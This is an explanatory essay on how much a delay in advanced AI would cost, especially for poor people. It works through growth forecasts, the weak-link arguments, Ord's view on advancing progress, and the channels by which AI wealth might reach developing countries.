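In the second case, AI raises the growth of her income from 2% a year to 5%. If she starts on $3 a day, she would reach $6.62 after 40 years without AI and $21.12 with it. If AI comes a year late, she reaches $20.52. Her income is about 3% lower in every year from then on, because 1.02 divided by 1.05 is 0.97. She loses 0.029 log units of income each year, or about 1.2 over 40 years, which is equal to the gain from having her income doubled for 1.7 years.

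| | Income doubles once | Growth rises from 2% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from AI over 40 years | 27.7 log units | 23.8 log units |
| Loss from a one-year delay | 0.7 log units | 1.2 log units |
| The same loss in years of doubled income | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Loss from a ten-year delay | 6.9 log units | 10.3 log units |
| The same loss in years of doubled income | 10.0 | 14.8 |

The total gain is slightly smaller when growth speeds up than when AI doubles her income once, but she loses more from a delay. In both cases, a year's delay loses her exactly what AI would have added in the last year of her life, because she reaches every level of income a year late and dies before she reaches the last one. That last year is no better than the first if AI doubles her income once, but it is the best year if growth speeds up, because her income is then more than three times what it would have been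 without AI.

Faster growth therefore matters most to the young. With a year's delay, someone with 70 years left would lose the equivalent of 2.9 years of doubled income, and someone with ten years left would lose about five months of it. The loss is the same in both cases for a person with about 24 years left.

Both losses would shrink if AI developers made up some of the lost time after a delay, or if narrow AI raised her income in the meantime. The second would also shrink if growth slowed again after a decade. If a doubling adds only 0.2 points to life satisfaction, even the larger loss is about a third of a point for one year.

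### What slightly faster progress is worth in dollars

Economists have tried to estimate the monetary value of progress because governments often have to compare it with other things they could buy. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Matt Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated in April 2026 that speeding up US technological progress by 5% for one year would be worth about $1.2 trillion.

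Clancy assumes that growth in GDP per person speeds up by 5% for one year, from 2% to 2.1%. Americans stay 0.1% richer than they would have been, which is $90 a year on a GDP per person of about $90,000. Over 25 more years of work and 340 million people, that comes to $765 billion. Life expectancy in the United States has tended to rise by about 0.1 years every year, and Clancy assumes that this also speeds up by 5%, which gives each person another 1.8 days of life. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest value in the US health department's range, those days are worth $479 billion. At the highest value, $1.5 million, they would be worth more than five times as much.

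Clancy's rough sum counts only Americans alive today and doesn't discount future benefits. A more detailed model discounts them, includes people not yet born and projects 300 years ahead. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the model calculates how much cash, paid out today, would leave people equally well off without the policy. With Clancy's default settings, the answer is again $1.2 trillion.

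The trillion dollars is the sum of small benefits to a very large number of people. Measured by the logarithm of income, the extra income is worth about as much to each American as 13 days on a doubled income. Clancy acknowledges that a gain this small is hard to get excited about, but argues that it adds up when so many people share it for so long.

Dollars are a bad measure of what poor people would lose, though. If faster progress also made the farmer 0.1% richer, she would gain $1.10 a year, about an eightieth of an American's gain. With logarithmic utility, the two gains add equally to well-being. A dollar estimate of the cost of delay will therefore mostly reflect what happens to people in rich countries, even when the argument for speed is about poverty.

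In the growth case above, AI adds three percentage points to growth, 30 times Clancy's 0.1. By the rough method, a year's delay would then cost Americans about $23 trillion in income alone. That figure depends on the assumption that AI would raise growth that much.

### Does faster progress also bring the end closer?

Clancy's $1.2 trillion estimate leaves out the possible harms of faster progress. An earlier paper, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), tried to include deaths caused by new technology. When Clancy revised it so that those dangers followed scientific advances more quickly, the estimated returns to science were still strongly positive but much lower.

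The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic objection in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He imagines civilization reaching every future level of science, wealth and wisdom a year sooner, and argues that whether this is good depends on what happens at the end of human history.

If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when an asteroid hits, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality of life, which may be much higher. But if something humanity invents causes the end, faster progress brings the end forward too. Humanity then goes through the same history minus one year, which Ord compares to skipping a good early track on an album.

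Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives simple formulas for the value of making progress happen a year earlier. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now and *v*ₑ the value of humanity's final year. The change is worth about *v*ₑ − *v*₀ if humanity's end date is fixed, and −*v*₀ if the end also comes a year earlier. A delay reverses the signs. So if a year now is worth 1 and the final year is worth 10, a year's delay loses 9 if the end date is fixed and gains 1 if the end is delayed too.

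Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad. With those numbers, moving faster is worth it on average as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. Ord also accepts that the sum could change if faster progress let humanity skip some of the danger in the missing year. Ord objects that people who argue for faster progress hardly ever discuss the question, although the answer could reverse their conclusion.

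The argument doesn't apply neatly to a delay in AI, because other progress, such as in vaccines, roads and safety research, could continue. When a reader objected that nobody can speed up all progress at once, Ord pointed to a passage in the essay which says that if faster progress is bad overall but good in some areas, it must be even worse in the rest. If so, Ord thinks it may make sense to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to slow down technology. People who want AI to wait for better safety research and laws are making this kind of argument.

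Ord's worry matters much less if only people now living count. If humanity destroys itself in 2300 instead of 2301, nobody alive today loses anything. Ord notes that someone who cares about one country or culture should ask whether progress makes that group end sooner, and the same question applies to the people alive today. Most of them will die of old age or illness within the next 80 years or so, whatever happens to humanity later. Since the end of each life is roughly fixed, a delay means they lose their last and best year, as in the two cases above. Better medicine could extend their lives, and they would then lose more from a delay.

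The chance of a catastrophe within their lifetimes still matters. If advanced AI would kill everyone soon after it arrives, a year's delay gives each person alive one more year of ordinary life, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Weighing that year against the better year they would lose if AI goes well requires a probability of catastrophe and a judgment about how much better life would become. Bostrom's model takes both as inputs.

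## How much faster could advanced AI make the world economy grow?

The earlier example, in which AI raised income growth from 2% a year to 5%, was only an illustration. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. Published estimates of growth with advanced AI range from almost no change to 30% a year, which would double the economy in less than three years. Many of the people who disagree about the size of the effect still expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they differ over how much the work AI can't do would hold back the rest of the economy.

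### Why growth might speed up

A firm can use its profits to buy more machines, but it can't make more people to run them. A farmer's first tractor saves a lot of work, but a fifth goes unused unless someone is free to drive it. So buying more machines isn't enough to keep an economy growing fast for long.

AI that could do people's jobs would change this, because a company short of engineers could rent more chips. As a made-up example, suppose that $100 worth of chips and robots does $50 worth of work a year, that the owners spend half of that, $25, on more chips and robots, and that $5 worth wears out. After a year, the owners have $120 worth. Output then grows by 20% a year for as long as the machines can do every job and there is enough energy, land and raw materials. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, simulates this loop, in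 which spending on chips lets AI do more tasks, this adds to output, and a share of that output is spent on AI again.

AI could also do research. A new technology usually gives the economy a one-time gain, and then growth returns to normal. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, points out that world growth has risen from below 0.1% a year in ancient times to about 1% around 1800 and 3% now, because far more people work on new ideas. About 20 million people now work in research and development, perhaps a thousand times as many as 2,000 years ago. The blog's best guess is that very powerful AI would multiply the world's research effort by more than 100.

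*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that total thinking by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as total thinking by humans. They accept that progress would speed up less in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

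A hundred times as much research wouldn't make the economy grow a hundred times as fast, though, because new ideas get harder to find. In the growth model that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), keeping ideas growing at a steady rate takes eight times as much research every time the stock of ideas doubles.

### Why a few hard tasks can hold back the rest

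Suppose each new house in a town takes one person a year to design and one person a year to build. With ten designers and ten builders, the town gets ten houses a year. If AI produces designs instantly and for free, the builders still finish ten. If all the designers retrain as equally good builders, the town gets 20. After that, better design software adds nothing, and the same 20 people can finish more houses a year only if something speeds up the building.

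Economists call tasks like building "weak links". Most real cases are less strict than the town example, because good designs can save some building work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, as in the town, more of one task can't make up for less of the other. When σ is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the other.

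Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where *s* is the share of GDP that now pays for that work. They set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than 1%. All the work that people could do remotely on a computer might be a third of GDP. Infinite amounts of that would raise output by about 19%.

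A 19% gain seems very low for unlimited free cognitive work, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the people who used to do this work don't do anything else. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain in the same model would be about 48%. The second is the value of σ. GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6, which would raise the gain from 19% to 87%.

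History gives the sceptics some support. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Computers are now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best ones in the early 1970s (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026, discussing Charles Jones's work), but growth didn't speed up. However, people still had to do most of the thinking. Advanced AI would do much of it, so this record is weaker evidence about how AI would affect growth.

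### What the models and surveys forecast

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got about 0.7 points, a difference that MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces to their different inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used newer experiments, in which workers using AI were 81% more productive, and estimated a total productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. These estimates are a poor guide to advanced AI because they cover only AI that helps people do existing tasks and leave out AI that invents new technologies.

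The GATE model gives much higher estimates. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70%. They then used more cautious assumptions: displaced workers never find other work, investors doubt AI will ever automate every task, and AI developers capture only part of the value they create. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

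GATE's default settings also imply 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that investing $25 trillion in AI would be worthwhile in 2025 alone. Potlogea and Ho present the model as a guide to what is plausible and don't trust its exact figures. It assumes that software can replace workers without robots, and it ignores the time businesses take to adopt new tools. But it also leaves out any help AI gives to research outside AI itself, which would make growth faster.

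Jones and Tonetti use their model to project growth under two scenarios. If automation continues at the pace seen across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to newer figures in Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Actual growth is already behind this faster scenario, which starts with growth of 4.7% in 2020.

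The numbers behind both paths are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the weak links. The model also has no separate stock of AI workers that could grow faster than the human population.

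*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very good track records, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to advanced AI with capable robots added. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% in 2050, and experts as a whole expected about 4%.

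In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave this rapid scenario only a 14% chance. That could easily be too low after the progress of 2026. But their answers imply that even becoming certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by only a percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement between experts came from differing views on what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The economists were also unsure how fast the economy would grow in the rapid scenario, giving an 80% range of 1% to 7%.

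More recent surveys have asked vaguer questions. In October 2026, 54% of 94 economists told the Financial Times they expected significant gains from AI in many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, according to 冷眸's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is far more optimistic than any of these groups and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

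| Estimate | Date | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | AI helps with a small share of existing work | 0.07 points a year added to US productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Same formula, larger inputs | About 0.7 points a year added |
| GATE, default (Potlogea and Ho) | 2025 | Enough computing power can automate any task | Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
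| GATE, cautious (Potlogea and Ho) | 2025 | Displaced workers stay out of work and investors have doubts | 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | 2026 | Automation continues at its past pace | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path (Jones) | 2026 | All machines improve as fast as computers have | 13% growth by 2040 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | Their own view of AI progress | 2.5% growth |
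| The same economists, rapid scenario | 2025–26 | AI beats people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% growth in 2050 |
| Economists surveyed by the Financial Times (冷眸) | 2026 | Their own view of the next ten years | 54% expect significant gains in many or nearly all G20 economies |
| Bayesian Investor | 2026 | Robots match typical workers by about 2030 | At least 30% growth by 2040 |

### Could an economy grow by 30% a year?

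In a 2021 report for what is now Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argued that AI could push world economic growth to 30% a year this century. The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth, reviewed the report and thought this very unlikely.

Davidson argued that growth already rose tenfold once, from about 0.3% a year to 3%, so it might rise tenfold again, to 30%. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends heavily on a guess about ancient growth. We can only be confident that growth has risen by about three percentage points. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be about 700 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation.

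He also doubted that more machines would give people more of what they want. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a million more of them won't get you across town any faster. Faster travel takes a new kind of vehicle, then new infrastructure, and the owners and workers of the old system will fight the change. Research has similar limits, because an AI that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories has to wait for someone to build one.

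Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. A lot of growth might not need new infrastructure, since AI could supply expert medical advice, teaching and engineering to everyone. If incumbents blocked AI in one region, another could adopt it and pull ahead, and others would probably follow.

They also disagreed about what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Benjamin Jones calculated that income per person would rise by 50%, and Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, those answers correspond to σ of about 0.37 and 0.67, so a modest difference in σ, which is uncertain, changes the gain from 50% to 300%.

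But even a quadrupling is only about five years of growth at 30% a year. For growth to continue at that rate, AI would also have to take over the other half of the work, much of which is physical. By the end of the exchange, both thought a short burst of such growth was more plausible than a long one.

This is why Bayesian Investor puts so much weight on robots, which it says could do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The main limits would then be things like energy, not human labor. Charles Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical and personal jobs for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, most of the case for slow growth no longer holds.

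### What AI has done to output so far

The cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of math, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The output of firms that use AI has not grown at a comparable rate.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years.

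US productivity growth has picked up recently, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. In their analysis, done mostly in June 2026, AI's own effect still seemed small.

AI's biggest effect on growth so far has come from building it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest data-center companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026. Building a data center adds to GDP immediately, but customers benefit only when it does something useful for them.

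Official figures also leave out some of the growth from the AI boom. Epoch AI estimates that they have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they exclude most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. GDP would also leave out much of the value of extra healthy years, which Conversable Economist suggests could matter more than AI's effect on growth.

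### What each side makes of the gap

Economists who stress weak links aren't surprised that AI has improved so much while output has barely changed. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy. Charles Jones argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, though he expects AI to eventually change the world much more than the internet did. He also warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who misuses AI needs to break only one link to do serious damage. If he is right, people would lose less from waiting in the early years than AI's abilities suggest, and caution would be more valuable.

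Advocates of speed can accept the same data. Planned Obsolescence already expected systems like GPT-4 to boost the economy once without permanently speeding up growth. On this view, growth takes off when AI can do whole jobs and run research projects, so slow growth before then is very weak evidence about later growth. Bayesian Investor adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

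Sceptics about AI's benefits worry that companies are spending far more on AI than they will earn back. The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey expect growth to continue for now, but they think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession.

The evidence so far doesn't favor either of the first two views, because both predict small effects from AI that mostly assists people. Their predictions would differ once AI did a large share of work on its own. In GATE, growth is in double digits by the time AI can do 40% of tasks. If AI were doing that much and rich economies were still growing by 3% or 4%, GATE would be badly wrong. One existing bet pays out if US output per person rises by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033, and the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per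 Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

### How soon average incomes would rise

People would probably notice if average incomes were 10% higher than they would otherwise have been. The table shows roughly how long it would take to reach that level at the growth rates above. It assumes that growth changes as soon as advanced AI arrives, so any delay in adoption would add to these times.

| Forecast | Growth with AI | Growth without it | Years until incomes are 10% higher |
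|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | 30% | 3% | Less than half a year |
| GATE, cautious | 12% | 3% | Just over 1 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path | 4.7%, rising to 7.3% after ten years | 2% | About 3 |
| All experts, rapid scenario | 4% | 2.5% | About 7 |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 2.5% | About 10 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | 2%, rising very slowly | 2% | About 35 |

The GATE figures are for total output, and people would have less to spend at first because so much of that output would go into building more AI. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't specify when advanced AI arrives, so both of their rows count from 2020, when their simulation starts. Acemoglu's estimate would imply a wait of more than a century, but it covers only ten years and assumes much weaker AI.

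With a one-year delay, someone with 40 years left to live would lose the equivalent of about two months on a doubled income if growth followed the slow path, and about seven months if the economists were right about the rapid scenario. The loss was 1.7 years in the earlier example, where growth rose from 2% to 5%.

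## Would the new wealth reach poor people?

Growth forecasts are averages, and an average can rise a lot while little changes in a poor village. In 1800, output per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali, according to Latham-Proença's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). It is now about 25 times higher. The technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually made people in Mali richer too, but it reached them so slowly that they fell further behind. AI might spread faster than steam engines did, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can already use some of it.

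### A century of progress in a decade

The World Bank (2026) says in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, its latest World Development Report, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of institutions. Poor countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and experienced managers, and training enough of them can take generations. AI could give millions of people some of that expertise much sooner, by text message or voice call.

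This is mainly a claim about access to expertise, because the Bank's growth forecasts are far more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that developing economies can sustain in the 2020s from 4.1% a year to 4.9%, which would make them about 8% larger after ten years than they would be without AI. Fitting a century of growth at 4.1% into a decade would take growth of almost 50% a year.

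In the same scenario, AI raises growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Poor countries could therefore gain from AI and still catch up more slowly than they would have without it. The estimates assume people keep using AI at today's rates and, like Acemoglu's, don't cover advanced AI.

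The Bank's conditions are also hard to meet. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, and almost 90% of ten-year-olds can't read a simple text. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda has published a national AI strategy. The Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million more Africans by 2030, but programs like this can't end a civil war or reform a corrupt ministry, and many extremely poor people live with one or the other.

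People in poor countries also use AI less than their work would allow. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. That is a 36-fold difference, but jobs in high-income countries are only about three times as suited to AI. In the World Bank's baseline scenario, the gap in AI use between rich and developing countries grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. Still, the Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains to lower use, which governments can do something about. Firms in six developing countries told the Bank they didn't use AI mainly because they knew too little about it and couldn't afford it.

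### Which jobs AI could change

The World Bank expects AI to threaten fewer jobs in developing countries than in rich ones, and to help almost as many.

| | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that generative AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that generative AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

For figures like these, researchers break each occupation into tasks and score how well AI could do each one. They built the index behind the Bank's figures from detailed Polish descriptions of what people in each job do, along with surveys and expert judgment, and applied the scores to employment in 137 countries. Jobs with high scores count as ones that AI might automate, and jobs with medium scores as ones that it might make more productive. So the 16.2% is the share of people whose jobs got a medium score, not the share who have been observed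 becoming more productive.

The Bank acknowledges that the scores don't show whether anyone uses AI in a job, rely partly on subjective judgment, and leave out new kinds of work. A shopkeeper in Malawi probably also spends her day differently from one in Kraków. The Bank's chief economist writes in the foreword that AI could automate more than a third of jobs in high-income countries, but the figure in the main text is 14.2%.

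Developing countries have nearly three billion workers, so even 4.5% of jobs is something like 130 million. These figures cover software that reads, writes and talks. If AI also learns routine manual work, the Bank projects that it could affect more than half of jobs in developing countries by 2035.

### Amodei's dream scenario

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) imagined much faster growth, a "dream scenario" of 20% a year in the developing world. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technologies, including medicines. At that rate, someone living on $3 a day would pass $8.30 in less than six years.

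Amodei thought 20% annual growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. He put the region's income at about $2,000 a head, and China's is roughly $13,000, so it would take just over ten years if income per person grew by 20% a year. If the 20% is total growth, and the population keeps growing by 2.5% a year, it would take about twelve. China averaged growth of around 10% a year in its best three decades.

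Amodei presented this as a goal and didn't expect it to happen by default. He was less confident that AI could produce growth in poor countries than that it could invent new technologies, because an economy depends heavily on what people and institutions do. He was even less sure that AI would bring the better government that many of the poorest countries badly need. At the end of the essay, he wrote that he didn't know whether the world he described was realistic.

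Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is gloomier about who would benefit. He repeats that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, but warns that wealth could become increasingly concentrated in Silicon Valley, which might become a separate economy that leaves everyone else behind. The world economy could then grow very fast while poor people's lives hardly improved.

### A ten-year lag

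Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving to help poor countries grow, has tried to estimate how much they would lose by adopting AI late. In his model, machines do a share *f* of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Output is

(*K* / *f*)^*f* × (*L* / (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*),

where *K* is the quantity of machines and *L* the number of workers. As machines get cheaper, they take over more tasks and growth speeds up. Poor countries follow the same path some years later.

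Automation saves less money where wages are low, which is one reason for the lag. In Latham-Proença's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle saves $15,000, but replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, loses $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates when they borrow to buy machines, and they have less reliable power and fewer managers who know how to reorganise a firm.

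*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) shows how falling machine costs can produce a fixed lag between rich and poor countries. The lag equals the time machines take to halve in cost, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to offset the poor country's disadvantage. If costs halve every three years and the disadvantage is tenfold, the lag is about ten years. At that rate, the $50,000 robot would take about 14 years to become as cheap as the worker in Lilongwe.

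A ten-year lag in adoption would leave average incomes in the developing world after 25 years at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. This assumes a 15-year transition to full automation and growth that eventually reaches 18% a year. Latham-Proença values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money for the 5.4 billion people in developing countries outside China. That is about $7,900 each, or nearly two years of their present average income.

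In this model, poor countries lose about as much from AI arriving a year later as from taking a year longer to adopt it. Advocates of speed can therefore use the $42.6 trillion as a rough estimate of what a one-year delay would cost. But governments could make up for the delay by using the extra year to build power lines and train people, if that sped up adoption by a year. An advocate of speed could answer that governments should do this anyway, and that a delay wouldn't make them more likely to.

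The dollar figure is a very high estimate, partly because weak links hold back growth much less in this model (where the formula implies a σ of 1) than in Jones and Tonetti's (where σ is set at 0.3). The model also assumes robots that can do almost all physical work, and Latham-Proença concedes that the argument is much weaker without them. By comparison, in an International Monetary Fund scenario with high AI adoption, AI raises output in sub-Saharan Africa by only about 4% in total over ten years.

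Rasmus Andersen, who read a draft, raised a different problem, which is that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Hundreds of millions of people still lack electricity more than a century after it reached New York. Latham-Proença accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume these countries would all catch up on AI. This makes helping them more urgent, but it also means a delay would do less harm, because people who would never have received the benefits don't lose them by waiting.

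### How growth elsewhere could reach a poor household

The new wealth could reach poor people most directly through lower prices. If AI makes factories abroad more efficient, the farmer pays less for a phone, a solar panel or a bag of fertiliser. If a family spends a fifth of its money on imported goods and AI halves their prices, its money goes about 11% further. That would help, but very poor families usually spend more than half their money on food, much of it local. And if AI-run farms abroad made grain much cheaper, the farmer would pay less for grain but also earn less from selling her own.

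Expertise could fall in price even more than goods. A chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough engineers might run with AI's help, and Latham-Proença counts this as a real reason for hope. But advice is most useful to people who can act on it, and a correct diagnosis does little for someone who can't buy the medicine.

Faster growth in rich countries would also increase demand for some exports from developing countries. Goods used to build AI systems made up nearly 17% of world trade by the end of 2025, up from about 13% in 2023, and developing countries supplied about a third of them, according to the World Bank. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand sold the most, and few of their people are extremely poor. Poorer countries are more likely to sell minerals and attract tourists. Mines employ few people, though, and their revenue helps the poor only if a government spends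 it on them. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes into batteries, but poverty there has fallen only slightly in ten years.

Investors may put their money into AI in rich countries instead of building factories, farms and power plants in poor ones, where labor is cheap and machines are scarce. Latham-Proença expects capital to flow from poor countries to rich ones while AI is taking off, which would raise interest rates for governments that already have record debts. But data centers accounted for more than a fifth of the world's investment in entirely new foreign projects in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. A finished data center, though, employs few people and uses a lot of electricity, which can make power more expensive for everyone else.

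The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion home to developing countries in 2024. Many of them clean, build, drive or look after old people. AI will probably take over this kind of work later than office work, so remittances could well rise at first, especially as rich countries age and need more carers. Remittances would fall if robots became able to do these jobs, or if voters who had lost their own jobs demanded less immigration. The poorest families often can't afford to send anyone abroad.

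Poor people could also own part of the AI industry. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money, and a global fund could do the same with shares in AI companies. Amodei thinks these companies, together with those that supply chips and build applications, could one day be worth around $30 trillion. A fund that owned a tenth of them and paid out 4% of its value each year would distribute about $120 billion annually.

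Nobody has a strong incentive to set up a fund that shares AI wealth with foreigners. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States or China, so those governments would collect most of the taxes on them and would face pressure to spend the money on their own citizens who had lost work. Amodei recommends progressive taxation to share the gains, but a national tax would help people in Malawi only if a government sent some of the money there.

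### The factory and call-center route

South Korea, Taiwan and China grew rich partly by making clothes, toys and electronics for export. Low wages attracted the first factories, and the profits paid for better machines and more skilled work. Robots could close this route by making cheap labor less of an advantage. Latham-Proença sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more competitive once factories elsewhere barely need workers.

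If AI stays much better at mental work than physical work, though, rich countries could have plenty of free software but too few manual workers, and poor countries have many young people who could make goods for export. Robots therefore matter even more to the poor than to the average person. They also make it harder to judge what people would lose from delay, because they would make the total gains from advanced AI much larger but take away one of the main ways those gains could reach poor countries.

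A delay could even help here, because it would give a country like Ethiopia more years in which low wages still attract factories. How much it would help is uncertain. Few of the countries where most extremely poor people now live were industrialising quickly before AI, so many of them weren't using the opportunity that AI would take away. Countries that have already begun to industrialise, such as Bangladesh, have more to lose.

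Office work for foreign customers offers another way out of poverty, and AI is already good at much of it. Call centers and similar businesses employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. Clients on one large freelancing website outsourced 39% fewer jobs to developing countries in 2025, with the steepest falls in work that AI can easily do. The World Bank reports that generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% for the office jobs it can most easily replace. Some other studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making workers more productive, while others find that it has had no measurable effect.

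Few extremely poor people work in call centers, but office-based industries matter more than you would expect from their share of jobs. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. A woman with an office job in Nairobi may also pay school fees for several younger relatives in a village.

### Why doesn't the world end poverty now?

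The world could nearly end extreme poverty without AI. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poor live. They estimated that cash payments of $170 billion a year would cut the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1%.

If governments knew exactly how much everyone had, they could achieve the same reduction for about $31 billion a year by paying each poor person just enough to reach the poverty line. In practice, they have to guess who is poor from what they can observe about a household, so some money goes to people who don't need it and some payments are larger than necessary. The program therefore costs about 5.5 times as much, but still only 19% as much as paying everyone.

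Extended to the whole world, the cost would be about 0.3% of world GDP, or $318 billion a year, according to Stanford's business school, where some of the research took place. The world economy grows by that much every five weeks or so. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* puts the cost at 14% of what billionaires gained in 2025 and calls it a "rounding error". The estimate uses the old poverty line of $2.15 a day, as *The low, low cost of ending extreme poverty* points out, so reaching today's line of $3.00 would cost more. Delivering cash in a war zone would also be harder than the surveys suggest. But the world could easily afford even twice the estimated cost.

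So a lack of money doesn't explain why extreme poverty persists. Sceptics can reasonably ask why the owners of AI would share their wealth when today's rich countries won't give 0.3%.

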